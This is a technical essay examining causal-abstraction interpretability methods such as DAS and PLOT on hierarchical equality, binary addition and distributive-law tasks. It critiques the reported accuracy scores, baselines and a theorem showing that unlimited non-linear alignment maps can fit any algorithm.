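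R must be orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles. Geiger and colleagues say this limits the search to rotations and rules out rescaling. An orthogonal matrix can also reflect, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this adds no power. Flipping the sign of a coordinate doesn't change which coordinates we copy. The restriction matters because a rotation can't compare two objects by itself, so it is natural to credit the network with the comparison if copying rotated coordinates has the effect of copying "w = x". Geiger and colleagues checked this assumption on untrained networks, and later work has questioned it.

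DAS is given no information about how the network represents "w = x" internally. Sutter and colleagues note that it relies on the output alone. The definition of causal abstraction requires a function that translates the values in the subspace (the set of rotated coordinates given to a variable) into True and False, and DAS never constructs one. It also tries only values that some input produces, while an eight-dimensional subspace can hold many others. A perfect score therefore establishes a weaker relation than the full definition describes. Sutter and colleagues call this weaker relation "input-restricted".

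### The experiment

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of ReLU units on 1.92 million examples of hierarchical equality. For each of the three algorithms (both equalities, left equality and first object), they generated 640,000 interventions to train the rotation and another 19,200 to test it. They tried layers of 16 and 32 units, and several intervention sizes. Finding a rotation took less than ten minutes on one graphics card.

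The table shows the resulting IIA. Each cell gives the scores for both equalities, left equality and first object, in that order.

| Search | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 16 units, size 1 | 0.88, 0.85, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 units, size 2 | 0.97, 0.85, 0.50 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 |
| DAS, 16 units, size 8 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.52 | 0.57, 0.56, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 |
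| DAS, 32 units, size 2 | 0.93, 0.92, 0.52 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.52 |
| DAS, 32 units, size 4 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.51 | 0.63, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.50, 0.52 |
| DAS, 32 units, size 16 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.49 | 0.67, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.50, 0.52 |
| Brute-force search over units | 0.60, 0.64, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.64, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.57, 0.54 |
| Nearest neuron-aligned map | 0.73, 0.60, 0.46 | 0.56, 0.50, 0.47 | 0.48, 0.49, 0.48 |

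The main result is a score of 1.00 for the both-equalities algorithm in layer 1. The layer has 16 units and each relation gets 8 dimensions, so the two relations fill the layer and the search only has to find how to divide it in half. With just one dimension per relation, the score is still 0.88.

According to the caption of the original table, these are scores on the training data, and each is the best of three runs with different random seeds on the same frozen network. Scoring on the training data is a minor concern here because a rotation with 120 adjustable angles has very little room to memorise 640,000 examples. Sutter and colleagues also reran the experiment with ten seeds and scored the alignments on held-out interventions, and their orthogonal maps gave the same pattern. Reporting the best run is reasonable for testing whether a good alignment exists, but it doesn't show how often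 the search fails to find one.

The two baselines at the bottom of the table are meant to show that rotation is necessary. The brute-force search tries groups of neighbouring units as the home of each variable and keeps the best. This is a weak competitor, because the order of units in a trained layer is arbitrary and there is no reason for related units to be next to each other. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight units out of 16, and only nine of them are runs of neighbours. Geiger and colleagues report that 32 hypotheses took 31 seconds, so at that rate they could have tried all 12,870 in under four hours. (For 16 units out of 32 there are about 600 million choices, which would take some 19 years.)

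The nine brute-force scores are identical to those in the same paper's table for its experiment on a language model. Two different networks on two different tasks are very unlikely to produce the same nine scores, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

The nearest neuron-aligned map replaces each rotated coordinate that DAS learned with a single unit. The matching procedure finds the largest entry of R (ignoring signs), pairs that entry's coordinate with its unit, removes both, and repeats until every coordinate has a unit. In the AND network, this would match y₁ with h₁ and bring back the swap that failed. On hierarchical equality, it reduces the score from 1.00 to 0.73, which is good evidence that this alignment depends on the rotation. But 0.73 is well above the 0.60 from the brute-force search, which also assigns whole units to variables. If the 0.60 is right, the brute-force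 search missed a better assignment.

Sutter and colleagues used a stronger search of this kind, which adds units to each variable one at a time, choosing the unit that reduces the loss most. It still generally did worse than the orthogonal maps. So rotating seems to help, though 0.60 is a poor measure of how much.

### How to read a score

A score of 0.60 may look like partial success, but an alignment that has found nothing already scores 0.50. To see why, suppose the four kinds of input are equally frequent, as they are in Geiger's notebook, and that we draw the base and the sources independently. Write L and R for the truth values of the left and right relations in the base, and L′ for the left relation in the source. (This R is a truth value and has nothing to do with the matrix.)

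If copying has no effect, the network still gives its answer for the base, which is whether L = R. After a left swap, the algorithm predicts whether L′ = R. These answers agree exactly when L′ is the same as L, which happens half the time, and the same reasoning applies to right swaps. When we replace both relations from separate sources, the prediction doesn't depend on the base relations, so the network's unchanged answer again matches it half the time. A network that always answers True also scores 50 per cent, because the labels are balanced.

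Now suppose the alignment has found the left relation perfectly, while copying the supposed right relation does nothing. The notebook distinguishes three kinds of intervention, and if they are equally frequent the score is easy to work out:

- Left swaps all succeed, for a score of 100 per cent.
- Right swaps do nothing, for a score of 50 per cent.
- When we swap both, the network combines the new left relation L′ with the old right relation R, but the algorithm combines L′ with the new right relation R′. They agree when R and R′ are the same, which is 50 per cent of the time.

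The average is (100 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 67 per cent. In general, this half-right alignment scores 50 per cent plus half the share of left-only swaps. Geiger and colleagues say only that they chose at random between replacing both variables and replacing one. If each choice was equally likely, left-only swaps made up a quarter of the interventions, and this alignment would score 62.5 per cent.

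DAS scores 0.67 for both equalities together in layer 2 of the 32-unit network. It could have found only the right relation, which would give 0.67, or rough versions of both. Finding only the left relation would also give 0.67, but then the left-equality algorithm should score close to 1.00 in the same layer, and it scores 0.65. Separate scores for left, right and joint swaps would show which explanation is correct, and they would be easy to report.

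### Why scores fall in later layers

In the 16-unit network, the both-equalities score drops from 1.00 in layer 1 to 0.57 in layer 2 and 0.50 in layer 3. Sutter and colleagues also found a large drop in the both-equalities and left-equality scores in the third layer. The obvious explanation is that the network gradually merges the two relations into a single answer, leaving no separate relations to copy.

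A layer that held only the answer would score exactly 50 per cent. Take the base (A, A, B, B) and two possible sources, (C, C, D, D) and (C, D, E, F). The answer to all three is True, so the layer holds the same thing in every case, and copying from either source has the same effect. But the algorithm predicts True after a left swap from the first source and False after a left swap from the second, so the network's output is right for one source and wrong for the other.

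A stronger argument applies to the last layer of any network of this type. The output is a weighted sum of the third layer's units, and rotating the layer doesn't change this. So after a left swap, the network's score for True over False is the sum of a, which comes from the coordinates we copied, and b, which comes from everything else.

Take two sources, one whose first pair is equal (contributing a₁) and one whose first pair is unequal (a₂). Also take two bases, one whose second pair is equal (b₁) and one whose second pair is unequal (b₂). If the network answers True when the sum is positive, the algorithm requires

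a₁ + b₁ > 0 and a₂ + b₂ > 0, but a₁ + b₂ < 0 and a₂ + b₁ < 0.

Adding the first two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 0, and adding the last two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ < 0. These contradict each other, so at least one of the four swaps must fail. The same argument works for right swaps and joint swaps, so no search can find an IIA above 75 per cent in the last layer. The AND network's hidden layer also feeds directly into the output, but this limit doesn't apply there because AND needs only one of the four sums to be positive.

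A low score in layer 3 was therefore inevitable and is weak evidence of what this particular network learned, although a score as low as 0.50 is consistent with the relations having merged. The argument doesn't apply to layer 2, because another ReLU layer follows it. The relations may have begun to merge there, or they may still be separate in a form that a rotation can't isolate. When Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, but such maps can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network.

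### A solution the search missed

With 16 units and size 8, the both-equalities algorithm scores 1.00 in layer 1 and the left-equality algorithm scores 0.90. These scores are inconsistent, because a network that implements the both-equalities algorithm also implements the left-equality algorithm. The left-equality algorithm is tested only with left swaps, and the alignment that scores 1.00 passes all of them using just its eight dimensions for the left relation. DAS should therefore have been able to reach about 1.00 for left equality too.

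The details of the experiment support this reasoning. Geiger and colleagues define the intervention size as the number of dimensions per variable, so the left relation gets eight dimensions under either algorithm. They describe training one network and then building a separate set of interventions for each algorithm, so both algorithms appear to have been tested on the same network. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. A reported 1.00 could be as low as 0.995, but even if all the failures were on left swaps, and left swaps were only a quarter of the total, the left relation would still score 0.98.

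The row for size 2 has the same problem, with 0.97 for the both-equalities algorithm and 0.85 for the left-equality algorithm. These scores are compatible only if left swaps made up less than about a quarter of the interventions. With 32 units and size 16, both algorithms score 0.99, so the scores are compatible.

Gradient descent probably got stuck. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the starting matrix is important for finding a good rotation, so they kept the best of three runs. Their batch size of 6,400 and limit of ten passes through the data also allow at most 1,000 updates to R. Training on both relations may make the search easier, because right swaps and joint swaps provide extra information about where to divide the layer. The missed solution is apparent only from the score for the other algorithm.

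In layer 3, the brute-force search scores 0.57 for left equality, while DAS never gets above 0.50. A search over all orthogonal maps should do at least as well as brute force at the same intervention size, because assigning whole units to variables amounts to using an orthogonal map that only reorders the units. This is another hint in the same direction, though I wouldn't put much weight on it given the doubts about the brute-force row.

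A score of 1.00 shows that an alignment with that score exists, but a low score shows only that DAS didn't find a better one in the runs it had. Geiger and colleagues suggest that when no algorithm scores 100 per cent, ranking the algorithms by IIA shows which one best approximates the network. That is risky if the search can fall ten points short of the best alignment. In the 16-unit network, ranking by IIA would wrongly place left equality below both equalities.

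### Can the equality subspace be split into objects?

Suppose DAS has found eight dimensions that behave like "w = x". They might encode whether w and x are equal, or they might encode w and x themselves, with later layers comparing them. Interchange interventions on the whole subspace can't distinguish these possibilities. In the second case, copying all eight dimensions would copy both of the source's objects, and the later layers would compute the same equality result as in the source.

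Geiger and colleagues therefore ran a second search within the subspace that the first had found. They kept the rotation for left equality fixed and trained another rotation on that subspace, trying to make half of its dimensions behave like the first object, w. If the subspace held w and x separately, it should be possible to replace w without changing x. Swapping those dimensions from (C, C, D, D) into (A, A, B, B) would then change the answer to False, whereas swapping a truth value would leave it True.

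The second search scored between 0.50 and 0.51 at every size. The test can give a positive result, since the same procedure split a similar subspace almost perfectly in the paper's language experiment. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the hierarchical equality network represents the relations in a form "entirely abstracted from the entities", and that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". Their conclusion bears on the old dispute about whether networks need built-in symbolic operators to handle equality, because on their reading an ordinary network learned from examples to compute two truth values and compare them.

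I think the conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The result adds less than it seems to, because the main table already shows that DAS couldn't find the first object anywhere in layer 1, with scores between 0.49 and 0.52. Any group of dimensions inside the equality subspace is also inside the layer, so DAS was unlikely to find the object there after failing on the whole layer.

The network may still encode the objects despite the failure on the whole layer. Sutter and colleagues also got about 50 per cent for the first-object algorithm, even with their flexible maps. But further experiments suggested to them that the hidden states do encode the first object's identity, and they attributed the low score to their maps' limited capacity. This is compatible with Geiger and colleagues' findings, because a layer can contain information about w outside the equality subspace, or so mixed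 with x that nobody can replace one without the other. But it does make a score near 50 per cent poor evidence that the information is absent, especially when the method missed a solution for left equality in the same layer.

A network could also store more than a truth value but less than the two objects. In the hand-built network, the left-hand units hold the difference between w and x. When w and x are equal, those units are all zero whichever object it is, so no one could recover w from them, and a search for the first object would fail on those inputs. When w and x are unequal, the units also carry the distance between them, which a truth value would not. A trained network could do something similar and still get the results that Geiger and colleagues report.

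An experimenter could check for this by copying the left subspace from several sources whose first pairs are unequal by different amounts. If the subspace holds only a truth value, the network's confidence in its answer should be the same for every source, whereas in the hand-built network it would vary.

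## What do comparisons of methods on this and similar tasks show?

Someone who doesn't know which layer DAS should search, or how many dimensions to give each variable, has to train a new rotation for every combination worth trying. That takes minutes on a network with three small layers, but the number of combinations grows with the size of the network. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) proposes a search that needs less computation and compares it with DAS on hierarchical equality.

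### How PLOT matches variables to units

PLOT is short for "progressive localization via optimal transport". The value of "w = x" is True or False and a hidden unit's activation is a number, so we can't compare them directly, but we can compare how intervening on each affects the output. If copying a unit's activation from source to base affects the output for the same inputs as copying "w = x" in the algorithm, the unit probably helps to represent that relation.

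The method has four steps:

1. Record the effects. For each of 1,000 pairs of base and source, copy each variable in the algorithm, and separately each of the network's 48 hidden units, and note how far the probabilities of True and False move. If the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source's first pair is unequal, copying the left relation flips the algorithm's answer from False to True, so the probability of True rises by 1. Copying one unit in the network might raise it by 0.07. The result is a list of 2,000 numbers for every variable and every unit, called its effect signature.
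2. Match the two variables' signatures to the 48 units' signatures by optimal transport, which gives each variable a weight on each unit.
3. Calibrate. For each variable, keep the units with the largest weights. Choose how many to keep, and how strongly to change them, by trying the options on another 1,000 pairs. The result is a "handle", which specifies which units to change and how far to move each one.
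4. Test the handles on new pairs.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. For a small example, suppose there are only two units, and we record only the change in the probability of True on two pairs of inputs. Both bases have the answer False. The source differs from the base only in the left relation in the first pair, and only in the right relation in the second. The left relation then has the signature (1, 0) and the right relation has (0, 1). Say unit 1 has the signature (0.6, 0.1) and unit 2 has (0.5, 0.4). The cost of matching a unit to a relation is the squared distance between their signatures.

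| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left relation | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Right relation | 1.17 | 0.61 |

Each relation has half of the goods to send, and each unit has room for half. Sending the left relation's goods to unit 1 and the right relation's to unit 2 has a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.39. The opposite plan has a transport cost of 0.79, so optimal transport chooses the first. Both units are closer to the left relation, so matching each unit to its nearest relation would have left the right relation without a unit. Optimal transport avoids this because it chooses all the matches together.

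Chang and colleagues also add a penalty that favours spreading the goods out, which speeds up the computation and produces graded weights. With a penalty strength of 0.4, the plan in this example would send about 0.37 along each of the two cheap routes and 0.13 along each of the others.

In the real network, each unit can hold only 1/48 of the goods, so each relation has to spread its half over at least 24 units, even if fewer are relevant to it. Calibration removes the excess by keeping at most 16 units.

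The weights of the remaining units add up to 1, and the handle multiplies them by the chosen strength. With six equally weighted units and a strength of 6, every unit moves all the way from its base value to its source value. If the weights are unequal, some units stop short and others overshoot, possibly to values that no input produces. So a PLOT handle is less constrained than a DAS intervention, which only inserts values from an actual run.

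### The result on hierarchical equality

Chang and colleagues used a network with three layers of 16 units, like the one in the original DAS experiment. Their objects came from a fixed list of 100, each with its own vector of four numbers, so the network never had to handle newly drawn vectors. They made ten runs with different random seeds.

They tested each relation on 1,000 pairs in which the base and source have different values for that relation, and on another 1,000 in which the values are the same. They kept the two sets separate because a handle that does nothing gets every same-value pair right and every different-value pair wrong.

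| | PLOT | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on pairs where the relation differs, ten runs | 0.9918 | 0.9936 |
| Average IIA, ten runs | 0.9931 | 0.9967 |
| Average time, ten runs | 3.94 s | 184.31 s |
| Average IIA, seed 7 only | 0.9955 | 0.9930 |
| Time, seed 7 only | 3.80 s | 184.04 s |

The times cover the whole search on a laptop processor, but not training the network itself. For PLOT, the search includes recording the effects, matching, calibrating and testing, and for DAS, training the rotations, choosing among them and testing. Using a laptop probably didn't put DAS at a disadvantage, since Sutter and colleagues found that DAS runs faster on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card for small networks like this one.

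PLOT was about 47 times faster than DAS, mostly because DAS had to search so many combinations. Chang and colleagues trained a DAS rotation for each combination of two relations, three layers and 16 sizes, which makes 96 rotations at an average of just under two seconds each. A third of these were in the last layer, where no rotation can pass all the tests. PLOT's advantage is that it can be used without knowing the right layer and sizes in advance. Someone who already knew them would need to train only two DAS rotations, which would take about as long as PLOT.

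Accuracy separates the two methods much less clearly, because both score close to the maximum. DAS leads by 0.0036 over ten runs, but PLOT's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.0127. With seed 7, PLOT leads by ten interventions out of 4,000. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues fixed the spreading penalty at various values instead of calibrating it. With small values, PLOT scored about 0.996 on pairs where the relation differs, higher than DAS. Hierarchical equality can therefore rank these two methods by how much computation they use, but their order on accuracy depends on the seed and on a tuning choice.

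The best assignment of whole units in the original DAS experiment scored only 0.73, but PLOT, which also uses whole units, scores above 0.99. This is a good reason to doubt that 0.73 was the best that whole units could do, so a rotation may matter less than the original experiment suggested. PLOT's score doesn't refute the earlier result, because PLOT was tested on a different network, could combine units from several layers and could overshoot.

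The original search missed a solution for the left relation alone, scoring no more than 0.90 in a 16-unit network. Using DAS, Chang and colleagues later trained a separate rotation for each relation and averaged 0.997 on the left one. The networks differ, but the higher score fits the suspicion that gradient descent got stuck in the original search.

Separate handles are a weaker test, however. The both-equalities algorithm also predicts what happens when we replace both relations at once, each from its own source. Chang and colleagues report no such swaps, and PLOT allows the two handles to share units. Scores above 0.99 therefore support separate claims about the left and right relations, but not yet the claim that the network keeps the two relations separate. Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA supports a match only on the pairs tested and doesn't establish an abstraction.

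### Binary addition: variables that depend on each other

In hierarchical equality, changing one relation never affects the other. Chang and colleagues also tried a task where changing one intermediate value can affect others, the addition of two four-digit binary numbers. Addition goes from right to left, and a column that totals two or more passes a carry of 1 to the next column. In 0111 + 0001 (7 + 1), the first three columns all pass a carry, and the answer is 1000 (8). If we intervene to remove the first carry, the other two disappear as well, and the answer becomes 0110 (6). Removing the second carry gives 4, and removing the third gives 0.

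The network reads one column at a time and keeps a state of 16 numbers between columns. It gets all 256 possible sums right. This task also has some ground truth. The first column affects the later digits of the answer only through its carry, and the network can pass information from that column to later ones only through its state after reading it. Any network of this type that adds correctly must therefore store the first carry, or something that determines it, in that state. The same is true of the second and third carries and the states after their columns.

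Chang and colleagues tried PLOT on the raw units and on coordinates from principal component analysis (PCA), which describes the state along the directions in which activations vary most. They also compared a single search over all four states with a two-stage search, which first chooses a state for each carry and then looks for units or PCA coordinates within it. In "guided DAS", PLOT chooses the state and DAS then learns a rotation within it. The scores are averages over five seeds, and doing nothing would again score 50 per cent.

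| Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT, one stage, raw units | 0.767 | 24.6 s |
| PLOT, one stage, PCA | 0.900 | 24.7 s |
| PLOT, two stages, raw units | 0.792 | 20.1 s |
| PLOT, two stages, PCA | 0.936 | 20.4 s |
| Guided DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 s |
| Full DAS | 0.991 | 54.7 s |

The methods do differ in accuracy here. The best version of PLOT is 5.5 points behind DAS, compared with less than half a point on hierarchical equality. Using whole units, which was good enough for hierarchical equality, works badly. One run suggests why. The one-stage search on raw units selected the entire state to copy for each carry. But the network also reads a digit of the answer from that state, so copying all of it replaces the digit along with the carry, and the result is wrong whenever base and source differ in that digit. Moving only the carry requires separating it from the digit, which a suitable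 rotation makes easier.

PLOT's speed advantage also shrinks, from 47 times to less than three. Guided DAS is the best choice on this task. It is as accurate as full DAS and about 3.6 times faster, because it trains rotations in one state per carry instead of four, which reduces the total from 60 rotations to 15. In the run that Chang and colleagues graph, PLOT chose the correct state for all three carries, and full DAS ended up with the same handles as guided DAS. An experimenter could have worked out the correct states from the network's design, without PLOT. The speedup would matter more in a network whose design doesn't reveal the correct states, and Chang and colleagues also test PLOT on a language model.

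### The distributive law: two rival algorithms

These comparisons all take the algorithm as given and measure how well a method finds it. A method should also be able to distinguish a right algorithm from a wrong one. Hierarchical equality is a poor test of that because two of its three candidate algorithms are compatible, and the first-object algorithm scores close to chance under every method tried so far.

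Sutter and colleagues constructed a related task in which the rivals are more evenly matched. The input is three pairs of objects. Write a, b and c for whether the first, second and third pairs are equal. The answer is True if a and b are both True, or if b and c are both True. Two algorithms compute this:

- And-Or-And computes "a and b" and "b and c", and answers True if at least one of them is True.
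- And-Or computes b and "a or c", and answers True if both are True.

And-Or and And-Or-And always give the same answer, by the distributive law, but neither contains the other's intermediate variables. Suppose only the first pair is equal in the base and only the second pair is equal in the source, so the answer to both is False. Under And-Or, copying b from the source should change the base's answer to True, because "a or c" is already True there. But "a and b" and "b and c" are False in both inputs. A layer that stored only And-Or-And's variables would therefore be in the same state for both, so copying any part of it would change nothing.

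The reverse case also works, with the first two pairs equal in the base and the last two equal in the source. And-Or-And predicts that copying "a and b" will change the answer from True to False. A layer that stored only And-Or's variables would represent the two inputs identically, so the answer would stay True.

Sutter and colleagues first trained networks with three layers of 24 units on the task alone. With linear alignment maps, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And, particularly in the later layers, where And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. These scores suggest that the networks learned And-Or, but Sutter and colleagues write that And-Or never got a high IIA in the later layers and may not be a true description of the network. This can't be checked, because nobody knows which algorithm these networks learned.

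Then they ran the kind of experiment that hierarchical equality still needs. Using interchange intervention training, they built one network to store And-Or-And's variables in its second layer and another to store And-Or's. They froze each network and tested both algorithms on it. In the network built for And-Or-And, linear maps indicated a perfect match with And-Or-And and gave about 0.75 for And-Or. In the network built for And-Or, they indicated a perfect match with And-Or and gave about 0.65 for And-Or-And. So linear maps picked the right algorithm both times, by 25 and 35 points. (With flexible non-linear maps the differences almost disappeared.)

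The wrong algorithm still scored above 50 per cent, the score for doing nothing. This is probably because the two sets of variables share some information. For example, if "a and b" is True, then b must be True. A plausible algorithm can therefore score 0.75 even when the network was built to do something else, so a similar score on a freely trained network does not establish that the network uses that algorithm.

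This test was easy in one respect, because the training gave each variable its own block of 12 units. A search over whole units also found the right algorithm. Researchers could check whether DAS can recover variables spread across a layer by repeating the experiment with the variables placed in randomly rotated coordinates.

### Looking for the algorithm instead of supplying it

DAS and PLOT both need someone to propose an algorithm. If the proposal gets a score of 0.78, neither method explains what is missing. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to get more out of such scores by asking which inputs a hypothesis works for. Their recipe has four steps:

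1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate alignment for a variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Sort the inputs into buckets. Draw a graph with a point for every input, and join two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links are present. The hypothesis works almost perfectly within that group, and the remaining inputs form another bucket.
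4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. If it succeeds, the division is more than an accident of the sample, and the features it relies on suggest what distinguishes the buckets.

They demonstrated the recipe on GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on a logic task. The input is six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and the answer is "(p and q) or r", where p means t₂ ≠ t₄, q means t₀ ≠ t₅, and r means t₁ = t₃. The fine-tuned model was 99.7 per cent accurate.

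Li and colleagues began with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer. As one would expect, DAS found an almost perfect alignment for it at the last token, but it also found an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs by how they behaved at that earlier site produced two buckets, one where "p and q" was always False and one where it was always True.

This is what should happen if the site holds only r. Swaps within the bucket where "p and q" is False succeed because the answer there is r, and swaps within the bucket where it is True succeed because the answer there is True whatever r is. Swaps between the buckets often fail. If p, q and r are each True half the time, the source has r = True in half of the swaps, and the network then gives True, as the hypothesis predicts. In the other half, the hypothesis's prediction is right only if "p and q" has the same value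 in base and source, which happens 10 times out of 16. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the observed 0.78.

The buckets therefore suggested that "p and q" was a missing variable. Li and colleagues added it and repeated the procedure. DAS found one site that matched the new variable almost perfectly and an earlier one that matched it only partly. Bucketing at the earlier site produced a group in which p was always False, which suggested adding p and q individually as the next variables down. After two rounds they had the whole algorithm. They concluded that the model computes "(p and q) or r" and not the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)". These formulas are another pair related by a distributive law.

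Li and colleagues describe this as recovering a hypothesis "from scratch", which is true only in a limited sense. The recipe had to be given p, q and r, though not the way they combine. One of the two classifiers took their truth values as its input, and a person had to recognise that "p and q" separated the buckets. The other classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as many features, few of them active at once) and mostly agreed with the first. Li and colleagues accept that the method works within a task and a candidate abstraction that someone has already specified, and call it "a structured program search". They trained the model only on right answers, so there is no independent record of its algorithm. The alignment searches they report cover p, q, r and "p and q", but not "p or r" or "q or r", the variables of the formula they rejected.

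A second experiment can be checked against earlier work by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who studied how a language model finds an item in a list of ten short statements, such as who filled which cup. The hypothesis that the model looks up the item by its position worked well near the ends of the list and badly in the middle. Li and colleagues' graph for this task had only 24 per cent of its possible links, but it divided the inputs in the same way, with positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 mainly in the good bucket and positions 3 to 8 mainly in the other.

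Hierarchical equality would be a harder case for this recipe than the logic task, although its formula is shorter. Suppose we again start with a hypothesis that contains only the final answer, and a site in the network holds just the left relation. Copying that site from source to base gives the predicted answer only when the right relation is the same in both inputs. The inputs would therefore sort perfectly into two buckets, according to whether their second pair is equal, and the buckets would reveal the missing variable. But the overall IIA would be exactly 50 per cent, the same as for a site that holds nothing. Li and colleagues treat a score at chance as a sign that an alignment is uninformative, and nothing in the score would lead DAS to this site over any other. A partial result does show up in the score on the logic task, because knowing r alone is often enough to get the answer.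 Knowing one relation alone doesn't help to predict the answer in hierarchical equality, so someone has to suspect that the relation is there before testing for it.

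## Can a network that cannot do the task still pass the test?

One way to check DAS is to run it on a network that has learned nothing. Such a network has no algorithm for hierarchical equality, so a high IIA would have to come from DAS's search.

### The untrained control

Geiger and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced DAS. They froze networks with random starting weights, which do no better than chance on hierarchical equality, and looked for the best rotation as usual. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the width of the hidden layer. They expected wider layers to help the search because they contain more random structure to search through.

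DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but the IIA went up once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Geiger and colleagues concluded that their expectation was right, and that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure".

The control results support that conclusion for small networks but count against it for very wide ones. The trained networks in the main experiment had only 16 or 32 units, so the control makes it hard to dismiss their near-perfect scores as products of the search. But in very wide layers, DAS made networks that had learned nothing behave more like the algorithm. A high score in a wide layer would therefore not show that the network had learned an algorithm, even if DAS assembled the behaviour from random pieces that were already there.

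Width could matter for two reasons. First, each unit in an untrained first layer responds to a random combination of the inputs. With sixteen units the search has few combinations to choose from, but among thousands, one is likely to come close to the distance between w and x. Second, the number of adjustable angles grows quickly with width. A rotation of 16 units has 120 angles, while a rotation of 1,600 units has about 1.28 million, twice the number of training interventions in the main experiment. At that width a rotation might memorise its training data, so only scores on held-out interventions would mean much.

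### A theorem about unlimited maps

An alignment map is any invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations, and a rotation is one kind. In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues suggested that an invertible neural network might work better if a layer encodes a variable non-linearly. They thought such a map would be hard to find and probably unnecessary.

Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if we allow every invertible map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions. (The abstraction is the weaker, "input-restricted" kind.) In plain words, the assumptions are:

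1. We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of vectors of arbitrary real numbers.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
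4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof numbers the inputs and turns the alignment map into a lookup table. In a layer with three units, for example, the map converts the activations for input 1, (A, A, B, B), to the coordinates (1, 1, 1) and those for input 2, (A, B, C, C), to (2, 2, 2). We assign the first coordinate to the left relation and the second to the right relation, and leave the third unused. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the left relation, the right relation and anything else an algorithm might store.

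If we copy the left relation from input 2 into input 1, the coordinates become (2, 1, 1), a combination that no input produces. The first pair of input 2 is unequal and the second pair of input 1 is equal, so the both-equalities algorithm predicts False. We can still choose which activations (2, 1, 1) stands for. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer False. Small changes to them don't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and we pick a set that no input produces. If we do the same for every other combination, all the interventions succeed. The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn and uses the spare coordinate to preserve information about earlier variables.

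None of this depends on how the network solves the task. Suppose we wanted to match the first-object algorithm instead, and assigned the first coordinate to the first object. Both inputs begin with A, so copying the first object changes nothing and the algorithm predicts True. We would then let (2, 1, 1) stand for activations that make the network answer True. The same network would match both algorithms perfectly.

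No map that stores each number in 32 bits can identify every possible input with a single coordinate, because an input has 16 numbers, or 512 bits. But memorising a training set takes far fewer bits. The 640,000 training interventions in the original DAS experiment involve at most 1.92 million inputs, few enough for each to have its own 32-bit label.

The theorem also doesn't cover networks that discard information. In the one-dimensional version of the hand-built network, the first hidden layer holds only the differences between objects, so the inputs (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1) produce identical activations there. Suppose we copy the first object from each input into the base (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5). The first-object algorithm predicts True for the first source and False for the second. Whatever map we use, the two swaps insert the same values and produce the same answer,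 so one of them must disagree with the algorithm. This mismatch may not occur in ordinary trained networks. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations in their hierarchical equality networks, although the task doesn't require a network to keep so much information.

### Why untrained networks are a separate case

The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, and no version of the theorem could include them. When the base input is also the source, the swap leaves the activations unchanged under any invertible map, so a network that gets half its inputs wrong will fail half of these swaps. Causal abstraction requires the effects to match for every swap, so an algorithm that solves the task can't be an abstraction of a network that gets some inputs wrong.

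IIA doesn't reveal this problem, because experimenters draw base and source separately, and two random inputs are almost never identical. When the inputs differ, the lookup table works just as well on an untrained network for swaps in a single layer, provided the network's activations are distinct and its later layers can produce both answers. So a network that only guesses could, in principle, score 100 per cent on randomly drawn pairs. Experiments are needed to show whether a map that scores well can be learned from examples and still work on new ones.

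### Flexible maps on hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map on a network with three layers of 16 units. The identity map leaves the activations as they are and assigns whole units to variables. The linear map is the orthogonal matrix from DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet, which splits the activations in half and repeatedly adds a function of one half to the other.

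This design makes even complicated functions easy to undo. For example, if the two halves are 2 and 3, we might add the square of the second to the first, which gives 11 and 3. To reverse the step, we square the 3 again and subtract the 9 from 11. In a RevNet, small trained networks replace the squaring, and more or wider layers make the map more flexible. The main experiment used a RevNet with ten layers.

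Scores no longer fell in later layers with the RevNet as the map. The fall depends on the choice of map, so it alone doesn't show where the network stores the two relations.

No rotation can pass more than 75 per cent of the tests in the third layer, so the RevNet must also have computed part of the algorithm there.

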